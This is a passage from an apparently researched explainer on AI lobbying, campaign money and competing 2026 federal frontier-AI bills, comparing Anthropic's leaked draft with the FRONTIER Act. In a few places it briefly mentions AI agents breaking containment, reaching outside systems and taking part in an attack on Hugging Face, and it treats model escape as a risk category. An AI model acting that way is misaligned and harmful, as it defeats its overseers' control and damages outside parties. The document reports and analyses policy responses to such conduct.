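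To critics who distrust the technology industry, the arrangement looked like companies funding the forum where lawmakers discussed how to regulate them. Free-market critics objected that the group was helping spread European-style regulation from one state to the next. The second complaint fits the bills better, since they put duties on developers and on businesses that use AI to make decisions about jobs, loans or housing, chiefly to prevent discrimination. Companies also fought several of the bills hard.

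Colorado passed such a law in 2024, and its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, had taken part in the group. The legislature later postponed the law's effective date. Maroney's bill passed the Connecticut Senate in 2024 but failed in the House, and Virginia's governor vetoed a similar one in 2025. If the forum's corporate supporters had hoped for mild rules that every state would copy, they didn't get them. The group dealt mainly with bias in existing systems, an issue Raji had accused Open Philanthropy's network of crowding out in Washington. It left catastrophic risk largely to others.

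## How do AI companies reach legislative offices?

AI companies employ lobbyists, send legislative aides on trips through their trade associations, and hire people who already know the Capitol, so they don't need a think tank or conference organiser to get a hearing. Their founders and investors also spend heavily on elections. Anthropic has even drafted a federal bill.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

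Lobbyists rarely mentioned AI until recently. The number of clients whose lobbyists listed it as a subject tripled in 2023, according to an analysis in Truthout by OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics. OpenAI hired its first federal lobbyists that November, according to Issue One (2026), which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that Anthropic registered earlier that year and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter. Three years later, Anthropic spent about 40 times as much in the same quarter. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

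The table gives each company's federal lobbying in 2026, in millions of dollars. The amounts cover every subject the company lobbied on.

| Company | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | nearly 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1 | 5.3 | usually over 3.0 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | about 3.0 | at least 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
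| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

The first column uses a list published by Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group critical of the industry, and the second uses Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Meta's third-quarter total comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and those for Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The entries for Google and Microsoft are their usual spending levels, which UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports, citing The Verge.

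Meta spent more in these nine months than Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI together, though much of its lobbying concerns children's safety on social media. The trade associations spend less under their own names. TechNet reported $440,000 in the second quarter and NetChoice $60,000.

Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for the six companies in the second quarter, up from 307 in the first. Alphabet paid for 111 of them and Meta for 86. The total is about one lobbyist for every 1.7 members of Congress (Issue One's figure is 1.5). Many of them don't work on AI, and many spend their time lobbying federal agencies. Even so, 324 is a large number compared with the three or four aides who cover all federal policy in a typical House office.

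Thirty-one of the 324 work for lobbying firms that represent at least two of the six companies, so an aide may hear the same point twice from one firm.

### What they talk about

Companies' lobbying reports for the third quarter list subjects well beyond catastrophic risk. Anthropic lobbied on AI provisions in the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls, President Trump's order renaming AI "superintelligence", and a bill that would make data centre developers pay for their electricity. Nvidia's subjects included 6G networks, quantum computing and export controls. OpenAI discussed copyright, cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, safety oversight, and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. There is a decent safety argument for the antitrust protection, since rival developers may hesitate to warn each other about a dangerous flaw if doing so could be treated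 as collusion. But a badly drafted exemption could also let them coordinate on matters unrelated to safety.

The companies want help from the government as well as lighter rules. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) cites a Financial Times report in which Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the lobbying has been as much about winning a supportive industrial policy as about deterring regulation. The lobbying topics listed in the report are rules on releasing new models, data centres, and whether developers publish their models' parameters. An office may therefore hear from Anthropic about both model safety and electricity prices in the same month, and a member who wants a data centre in the district has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

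### What companies don't have to disclose

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies to report every quarter how much they spent, who lobbied for them, which subjects and bills they discussed, and which chambers and agencies they contacted. They don't have to name the members or aides they met, say which side of a bill they took, or break down their spending by subject. From a filing, the public can learn that Anthropic lobbied on the Kids Online Safety Act, but not whether it wanted the AI provisions stronger or weaker.

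The law also defines a lobbyist narrowly, as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time for a given client on lobbying. This excludes a company's safety researcher who briefs a committee for an afternoon and a chief executive who occasionally phones a senator. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum to engage with governments on AI policy. The Forum said it didn't plan to lobby, which is consistent with that purpose because much engagement with governments isn't lobbying in the legal sense.

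Even the spending totals are inexact. Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, which also covers lobbying of state governments, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the definition in the lobbying law. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), says the three spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, but their own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the different definitions. A likelier reason is that POGO added the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, which a company's own total should already include. Adding those fees may also explain why Infobae puts Nvidia's 2025 spending at $6 million and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts it at $4.9 million. By either figure, Nvidia's spending rose sharply from $640,000 in 2024.

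Spending totals may capture little of a company's lobbying effort, as Nvidia's case also shows. The US government had blocked Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China, at an estimated cost of $50 billion in sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump several times in 2025, and Trump relaxed the ban in July and lifted it in December. A company with such access to the president can get a result that members of Congress who favour export controls then have to try to reverse by legislation.

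### The Austin trip

In May 2026 the ITI Institute, a non-profit arm of the trade association Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that the aides met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws.

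The trip's guests were well placed to influence AI legislation. They included senior counsels on the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that oversees AI, who would handle most AI bills, including the drafting, and an aide to Tom Emmer, who as majority whip counts and gathers Republican votes. The legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee also went. Lieu and Foushee co-chair the House Democrats' AI commission and would shape their party's response to a bill.

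House rules allow aides to accept this kind of trip if it is connected with their official work, the Ethics Committee approves it beforehand and they disclose it afterwards. An organisation that employs lobbyists can generally pay only for a short visit to a one-day event, while a non-profit that employs none can pay for up to four days within the United States. Lobbyists may not organise the trip or travel with the aides, but they can meet them at the destination. Because the limits depend on which organisation pays, a trade association can have a sister non-profit that qualifies to pay for the longer visit.

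On 4 June, four days after the aides came home, Obernolte and Trahan published their 269-page discussion draft. The main provisions were almost certainly settled before the aides left, because negotiating and writing a text that long takes more than four days. Industry had also been asking for preemption for years. At most, the trip could have affected late changes, although Shaw's headline connects the two events.

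Industry seems to have got part of what it wanted in the draft. ITI and its members had lobbied for preemption, limits on developers' liability and voluntary safety standards. The draft barred states from passing new AI regulations for three years, but it required large developers to have an outside body audit their safety twice a year. ITI's chief executive, Jason Oxman, praised the draft and looked forward to "preemptive federal AI legislation". J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog, said it "strips states of their authority" to deal with harms to consumers.

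The trip probably mattered more afterwards, when companies and other groups would ask for changes to the draft. The aides reading those requests would have spent three days with Google and Nvidia, and would know whom to call at the companies with a question about, say, the cost of an audit. Public Citizen could write to the aides but would not have had the same personal contact. This doesn't show that any aide changed a clause because of a dinner, and some presumably came back with a better understanding of chips and data centres. A fairer trip would have included somebody who thought the industry was wrong about preemption.

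### Pressing lawmakers to doubt the danger

In 2024, a few months after its reports on fellows, Politico described a loosely coordinated campaign, led by IBM and Meta, to persuade Congress that AI was less an existential danger than a business opportunity, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch also took part. IBM and Meta had a commercial reason to dislike a licensing system, because both released models that anyone could download and modify, and licensing would have made that much harder. They could also argue sincerely that licences would entrench OpenAI and Google.

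Politico credited the campaign with getting important lawmakers to tone down their warnings. Lieu had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out, and called for regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the House AI task force, he said that before legislating, "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm". The question was reasonable, and safety advocates had often failed to answer it in terms a legislator could use.

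After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Obernolte told Politico that licences for frontier AI were "the wrong path" and that his colleagues had become more realistic. He said AI could do serious harm, but that the harms did not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world".

Obernolte's position matches IBM's, but he has a degree in AI and had been dismissing evil robots since 2023, before most of these conversations can have taken place. The lobbyists could still give him allies, because other members who had heard the same case now doubted the danger too. Lieu is better evidence for the campaign's influence because his position changed, though he had also spent the year learning about the subject.

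Two years later Obernolte was sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, a partial reversal of his earlier position. In 2024 he rejected licences, which would let the government decide whether a company may release a model. The 2026 bill makes developers plan for severe risks, and the June draft made them submit to audits. He could support both requirements and still oppose licensing. But he now took severe risks from the largest models seriously enough to legislate on them, which he hadn't seemed inclined to do before.

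The politics of preemption may explain a good part of the change. Companies wanted preemption more after 38 states enacted over 100 AI laws in 2025. Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, written during that year's debate, pointed out that a moratorium on state AI laws had failed to get even 50 votes in the Senate, where a future attempt would probably need 60. Republicans who wanted preemption therefore needed Democrats, who wanted federal safety rules in return. The June draft is roughly that trade. The Hugging Face attack happened in July, so it can't explain the draft.

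Industry's position had also changed. In 2024 IBM and its allies argued that frontier models didn't need special rules, and in 2026 a leading trade association praised a draft that included mandatory audits. Obernolte may have followed the companies, or they may have accepted audits because he and Trahan had made them a condition of preemption. His public statements and bills are consistent with either explanation. Lieu's position changed more than Obernolte's. In 2024 he was asking what the threat was, and in July 2026 he co-sponsored the kill switch bill, so any influence IBM and Meta had on him didn't last.

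### Moves between Congress and industry

A company can also hire people the offices already know. Bloomberg Government describes several small lobbying firms that have benefited from AI, including one run by a former Google antitrust lawyer who had handled the company's relations with Congress and another run by a retired Virginia congressman. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, whose partner companies include OpenAI, told Bloomberg Government that if you had lobbied on tech policy, you have "probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist". Former officials also take less obvious jobs. Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor, started Project Blueprint in September 2026 to improve relations between the AI industry and Democrats, and hired Jay Carney, a former press secretary to President Obama who later worked for Amazon.

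People also move from AI companies to Congress. The fellow who joined Senator Richard Blumenthal's office in 2023 came directly from OpenAI, though Horizon, not OpenAI, paid for the fellowship. These individual cases don't show how many people move between Congress and the AI developers. LegiStorm counted 866 members and staff who became lobbyists in 2025, but that figure covers every industry and excludes aides whom companies hire as policy advisers with no lobbying duties.

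The law restricts lobbying by former congressional aides, but only the better-paid ones. House aides who earned at least three-quarters of a member's salary, or $130,500, may not lobby the office or committee they worked for until a year after leaving. The median legislative assistant and the median legislative director in House offices both earn less, so they can lobby their old boss as soon as they leave. The median committee counsel earns enough for the ban to apply but may still advise a company on whom to approach and what to say, as long as someone else contacts the office or committee.

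### Money for and against Alex Bores

Campaign donors may reach a legislator without ever asking for a meeting. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, wrote the state's AI safety law. When he ran for Congress in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district in the summer of 2026, the super PAC Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat him. The Lever, an investigative news site, gave this figure in a review of campaign records that Truthout republished in September. The super PAC's largest donors include Brockman, Andreessen, Horowitz, Conway and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

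Public First Action spent $12 million supporting Bores. Together, the two groups spent more than $20 million on one House primary, enough to pay about 250 House legislative assistants for a year.

The Lever reports that Public First Action has received $40 million from Anthropic, most of what it has raised. That total is double the February gift, which Anthropic had barred the group from using to influence federal elections. The group's $12 million in spending for Bores, a congressional candidate, seems to conflict with that restriction, but the later money may have come on different terms, or the group may have used other donors' gifts. Such a restriction also has limited effect, because a grant that covers a group's other work frees the rest of its budget for elections.

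There is more money on the side of no AI regulation than on the side of regulation. Leading the Future had about $100 million, and Meta was funding its own committees for state contests. Tech Oversight counted more than $190 million from technology companies in super PACs for the midterms, although that includes companies with many interests besides AI. But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The Bores race alone shows that this isn't so, and POGO itself notes that some companies favour more oversight.

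It is doubtful whether such spending wins elections. Transformer compares Leading the Future with Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, and argues that Fairshake got friendlier legislation mostly through good marketing, with only weak evidence that it swung races. The money could therefore be more effective with legislators than with voters. A state lawmaker who saw what happened after Bores wrote a safety law might hesitate to write another, even without proof that the advertisements worked. The same lawmaker can infer from Public First Action's $12 million that help may be available, and for sitting members of Congress that prospect could matter as much as a briefing.

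### The House Democrats' AI commission

In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries set up a Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which he later cited on television as evidence that his party would meet the danger with an "aggressive framework". The commission's five members are Lieu, Foushee, Josh Gottheimer, Frank Pallone and Zoe Lofgren. The Lever found that AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors gave them outsized support during the 2026 campaign, though the details it reports vary considerably by member.

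Conway and his wife gave $44,000 to the joint fundraising committee of Lofgren, who holds a safe seat in California, and another $14,000 to her own campaign, the most a couple can legally give directly. Leading the Future endorsed Gottheimer in April although he had no primary opponent, and OpenAI's chief congressional lobbyist gave him a modest sum. Public First Action also ran television ads praising Gottheimer, and it spent $1.6 million to help Foushee beat a progressive challenger in North Carolina. The Lever bases its case against Lieu on his record, which includes criticizing antitrust action against technology companies and, until recently, warning that regulation could hold back innovation.

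Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, objected when Jeffries made the appointments, citing the members' long record of deference to Silicon Valley. His complaint is more persuasive than the suggestion that donors bought the commission. If the members already leaned towards the industry, donors had good reason to support them and no need to change their minds. Gottheimer's backing from two rival groups is even less likely to be an attempt to buy him, and more likely shows that both expected him to have influence.

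The members' bills also don't fit the idea of a captured commission very well. Lieu co-sponsored the kill switch bill in July, and Gottheimer announced the Stop Rogue AI Act with a Republican. But a kill switch is little burden to a large developer if it can already shut its models down. The Lever points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, despite disagreeing on safety, both want many more data centres, while progressive Democrats want to slow their construction. Because the two companies agree on data centres, the members' choices on that issue would be a better test of the donors' influence than their choices on safety.

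The stakes rose in November, when Democrats won the House. Pallone and Lofgren were the senior Democrats on the Energy and Commerce and science committees when Jeffries appointed them, and a committee's senior minority member usually becomes chair when the majority changes.

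## What happened when Anthropic drafted a federal AI bill?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a draft bill to regulate frontier developers, including itself. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan already had a bill on the same subject in the House, and most people who read Anthropic's draft judged it against theirs.

### The bill already in the House

Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill preempting state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities, had moved her to join him.

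The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would freeze state rules on how companies build AI models for three years, in exchange for federal audits of large developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). States could still regulate how people use the models. The federal duties, which include publishing a safety plan, would apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained the most powerful models. Each violation could cost a company up to $1 million a day. The duties would also lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them.

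The sponsors opened a public inbox for comments when they published the draft in June, according to a forum review titled *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. Objections came quickly. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, and Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation and Public First, both of whom opposed preempting state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry groups also objected, but calls the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action.

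On 23 July the sponsors introduced the part on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. In a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the preemption clause now covered only state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. That is narrower than the June freeze, but the summary mentions no expiry date. The clause bars "new substantive obligations", but the summary names three laws already passed as its targets: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

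The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places more duties on larger developers. Any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours. Companies that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years need a public safety plan and a yearly audit. The largest, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period, must hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether the plan is good enough. The evaluator must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which depends heavily on judgement because there is no agreed way to estimate the probability of losing control of a model.

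In the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a columnist called these the strongest federal proposals so far. In September, Obernolte told Saxena that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces of the June package could come back together for a floor vote in December.

Then the Democrats won the House. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of her rewrite, which would use "floor preemption" to let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month.

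For industry, a federal law loses much of its point if those state laws survive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions, and even then the savings presumably require states to stop adding their own rules.

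### How Anthropic's draft became public

Anthropic had published a policy proposal in June called the Advanced AI Framework. It asked for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and regular risk reports, and set a condition on federal preemption of state law. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quotes the company as opposing any preemption unless the federal law was "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today".

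On Friday 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic's representatives had been circulating on Capitol Hill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report, says Politico relied on three people with knowledge of the effort. Anthropic confirmed the draft and said the bill implemented the June framework. Its spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

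Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave a longer answer on X within days. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reproduced most of it along with his objections. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill, so the company had turned it into one and shared it with offices already working on the subject. The draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because ideas such as pacing AI development were too new to put into legal language.

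His account is easy to believe. Congressional aides kept asking Orpheus for bill text in 2023, and small offices welcome drafts, a kind of help that political scientists call a legislative subsidy. Interest groups of all kinds circulate draft text. The Center for AI Policy published a model bill in 2024, and the policy writer Dean Ball published a complete draft statute under his own name, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. Ball's version included a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The freeze in the June 2026 draft also lasted three years, though the sponsors may have chosen that length independently.

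Anthropic's draft was not open to public criticism until Politico published it, unlike Ball's text, the Center for AI Policy's text and the Great American AI Act.

### The two bills side by side

The FRONTIER Act column below is based on the bill's text and its sponsors' summary. The other column is based on CNA's report and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), a critical article in Transformer.

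| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary, by order | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Harm that must be at stake | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Where the harm must come from | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model acting without oversight; escape from control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; escape from the developer's control |
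| Evaluators | Need a licence from Commerce and proof of independence from the industry | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who hires and pays them | The developer | The developer |
| Warning of imminent danger | Evaluator tells Commerce within 72 hours | The same |
| Security | Safety plans explain how developers protect their models | Developers must run a security programme |
| Later federal standards | Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety plans and evaluators | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |
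| State laws overridden | Rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting | The same subjects, plus state action to suspend a model |

### Who could stop a model, and on what proof

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary can suspend or restrict a model before any hearing. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and it can cover the company's own use of the model as well as its release. A provisional order lapses after 45 days. A final order needs written findings and lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes new findings. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

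Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge before a model could be blocked. According to Hashim, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, pointed out that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. He also objected that Commerce would have to explain why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

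Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He compared it to urgent workplace safety cases, in which officials go to court. Mowshowitz answered that in those cases the government can get a temporary restraining order without notice, and that an error with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. The comparison is more useful than either of them allows, because a court can be fast enough if the law lets it rule before hearing the developer, which would be a small change to the draft. Cimino did accept that the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

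Anthropic had its own reasons to prefer a judge to a cabinet secretary. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*, export-control restrictions then forced Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models from 12 June until 1 July. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought that even someone who took safety seriously might want weaker emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly.

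Distrust of the president doesn't explain the whole draft, though. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and the president doesn't control state judges. A company might well want one decision-maker instead of fifty, but that is as much a business reason as a safety one. The draft also doesn't seem to protect Anthropic from a repeat of June, since Cimino said it doesn't change the government's export controls and other national security powers.

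The clause on state courts led Calvin to conclude that the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. For example, Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an injunction against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. It is unclear whether a court will grant the injunction, but under Anthropic's draft a state court probably couldn't.

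Mother Jones objected that Anthropic's bill would let only Commerce suspend a model. The same objection applies to the FRONTIER Act, which makes its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The harm threshold got most of the press attention, and Mother Jones called it alarming. The article is right that the government couldn't block a model that seemed likely to kill a few people or cause $900 million in damage. But it goes too far in saying that the government couldn't regulate such a model at all, because the draft's duties on testing, disclosure and evaluation don't depend on an imminent disaster.

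Cimino said Anthropic's draft took its numbers from California law, and the same numbers appear in the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. Any criticism of them therefore applies equally to the FRONTIER Act, which some critics preferred to Anthropic's draft. The main difference between those two bills is which dangers count. According to press accounts, a model that helped somebody make a nerve agent could be blocked under the FRONTIER Act but not under Anthropic's draft, which lists only biological weapons.

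Mowshowitz argued that the summer's events had made the threshold look worse. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so he thought the draft would have required no response to it. He seems to be wrong about reporting, because Cimino said the draft requires developers to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. But he is probably right that the government couldn't have used the blocking power based on what those agents had done. It would have had to show that something far worse was about to happen. Cimino agreed that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

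### Evaluators chosen by the companies they evaluate

Under both bills, the developer chooses and pays its evaluator. Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the result, as the FRONTIER Act does for its yearly audits. This removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but an evaluator who is too strict may still not get next year's contract.

The FRONTIER Act deals with this mainly through licences. An evaluator has to show that it is independent of the AI industry, submit its methods for approval and report its funding. It loses its licence if it breaks its obligations. Bullock warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". He said Anthropic might trust itself to choose a good evaluator, but asked whether it trusted OpenAI to do the same. Cimino said the company was working on requirements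 for evaluators and on ways to prevent "evaluator shopping".

Licensing isn't a complete answer either. The FRONTIER Act gives a licensed evaluator immunity from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct. This immunity should help attract evaluators to a risky business, but it also gives them less reason to be careful, because they can't be sued for carelessness.

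Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce writes the licensing rules, whereas under Anthropic's draft it couldn't write new standards. Because the draft would also override state laws, any tightening would need another act of Congress. This is an odd choice for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark, as Hashim points out, thinks AI may be able to improve itself without human help next year. The FRONTIER Act is more flexible, but Commerce may only raise the computing power, revenue and spending thresholds that determine which companies are covered, not lower them. A smaller company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would therefore escape the strictest duties.

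### What the draft did better

Bullock called the draft a "pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and more than other frontier labs had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act at a time when politics had moved towards safety. According to Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock thought the wording competent despite a few clear mistakes. He remarked that "Claude is a pretty good legislative drafter", apparently assuming that Anthropic's own model had helped write the bill.

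He preferred the draft's rules on evaluators' access to information, though he thought they might violate the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. He also liked the requirement to employ evaluators continuously. Both changes would strengthen requirements already in the FRONTIER Act, which calls for "ongoing assessment" and access to unredacted records, staff and systems.

Hashim was much harsher, but he credited the draft with good provisions on company security and with covering escapes from containment and the risks of AI that automates AI research. Security matters for catastrophic risk because someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the developer's safeguards. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to explain how they protect their weights, and Commerce could set a minimum standard. Anthropic's version directly requires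 developers to "maintain a robust security program", according to a spokesperson quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

Cimino also pointed out that a court could halt a company's internal use of a model. Mowshowitz called this a big improvement on earlier rules and said it would have been a "complete non-starter" before the Hugging Face attack. But the FRONTIER Act had already included this power in text dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack.

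Several of the harshest critics were people Anthropic might have expected to be friendly. Alex Bores, the New York assembly member, asked how anyone could look at the summer's events and think a bill devised in June was sufficient. He had an obvious interest, having written one of the state laws the draft would override, but he had also run for Congress with the backing of Public First Action, the main recipient of Anthropic's political funding. Hashim, another critic, writes for Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close ties to Anthropic.

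### The promised revision, and December

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption language, which he said was "not precise enough". He wanted it to be clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He said the bill should keep some preemption because some members of Congress wouldn't vote for a bill that put no limit on state or federal regulation. That was true of many Republicans in October. It mattered much less after Democrats won both chambers in the election, although a bill would still need some Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate.

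Anthropic wanted states to keep a say over shutdown, and it was making a similar case to them. On 15 October, the day before the leak, it wrote to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, that officials should be able to ask a court to block a dangerous model. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that in the letter Anthropic also opposed requiring "kill switches" for whole models and preferred narrower steps, such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer.

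As of early December, no member of Congress appeared to have introduced the draft, and Anthropic did not appear to have published the revised version. A note from the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), described Anthropic's bill on 5 November as an early private draft and one of several competing proposals. The FRONTIER Act was also unfinished, and its two sponsors disagreed over preemption. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January will have to be reintroduced, so someone will have to choose which text to use.

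A private draft can matter most at this stage. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had offered its bill as a "template or anchor", meaning that people bargain from whatever text already exists. The 50-person threshold, for example, went from California law into the June draft, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's text, and by October Cimino could defend it as an existing standard. It is much less clear that Anthropic's draft anchored anything. The company's preemption clause was broader than the FRONTIER Act's, and five weeks after the leak Trahan moved hers in the opposite direction, though the election probably explains that better than the reaction to Anthropic does.

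The leak let people outside Congress comment on the draft. Within days, lawyers and campaigners had found the self-certified evaluators, the one-sided instruction to the court and the limit on state courts, and Anthropic had agreed to revise part of the text. The aides who already had the draft may have noticed the same problems, but none had said so publicly. Cimino didn't name the offices, and lobbying reports don't require him to. If Politico's three sources had kept quiet, an office could have copied a clause into its own bill, and outsiders could not have known that a frontier developer wrote it.

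## How could an adviser's commercial interest distort what a legislator hears?

Once Anthropic's draft bill leaked, critics could compare it with the FRONTIER Act clause by clause. Nobody can do that with what a lobbyist tells an aide in a meeting, which is how most advice reaches offices. An adviser with a financial stake can mislead an office without lying, by staying vague, choosing which studies to show, helping with some bills and ignoring others, or steering the conversation towards certain risks. Economists have mathematical models of vague advice and selective evidence, and political scientists have a model of free help with legislation. There is much less theory about how advisers steer attention towards particular risks.

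### Vague advice

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel modelled an adviser who knows something a decision-maker doesn't and wants a somewhat different decision than the decision-maker would. The adviser faces no penalty for what they say, and the decision-maker can't check it. Economists call this cheap talk.

Suppose a committee aide is drafting a bill that requires audits of AI models, and wants to give developers exactly as much time to prepare as they need. The aide knows only that they need between zero and ten months, with every value equally likely. A developer's lobbyist knows the true figure but always wants one month more. For both, dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the time the bill allows and the time they want.

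The lobbyist can't usefully name a figure. If the aide believed it, the lobbyist would add a month to what the company needs. The aide would expect that and subtract a month, so the lobbyist would add two, and soon the figures would mean nothing. But the lobbyist can credibly say "short" or "long" if both take these to mean under or over three months. On hearing "short", the aide allows 1.5 months, the middle of that range, and on hearing "long", 6.5 months. If the company needs two months, the lobbyist wants three, which is closer to 1.5 than to 6.5, so the lobbyist honestly says "short". If the company needs five months, the lobbyist wants six and says "long". If it needs exactly three, the lobbyist wants four, which is equally far from both, so the lobbyist never gains by lying.

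In the general version the truth lies between 0 and 1, and *b* is the adviser's bias on that scale, here 0.1. At each boundary between two messages the adviser has to be indifferent between them, and this makes each range longer than the one below it by 4*b*. In the example, the ranges are three and seven months long. So *N* ranges fit on the scale only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

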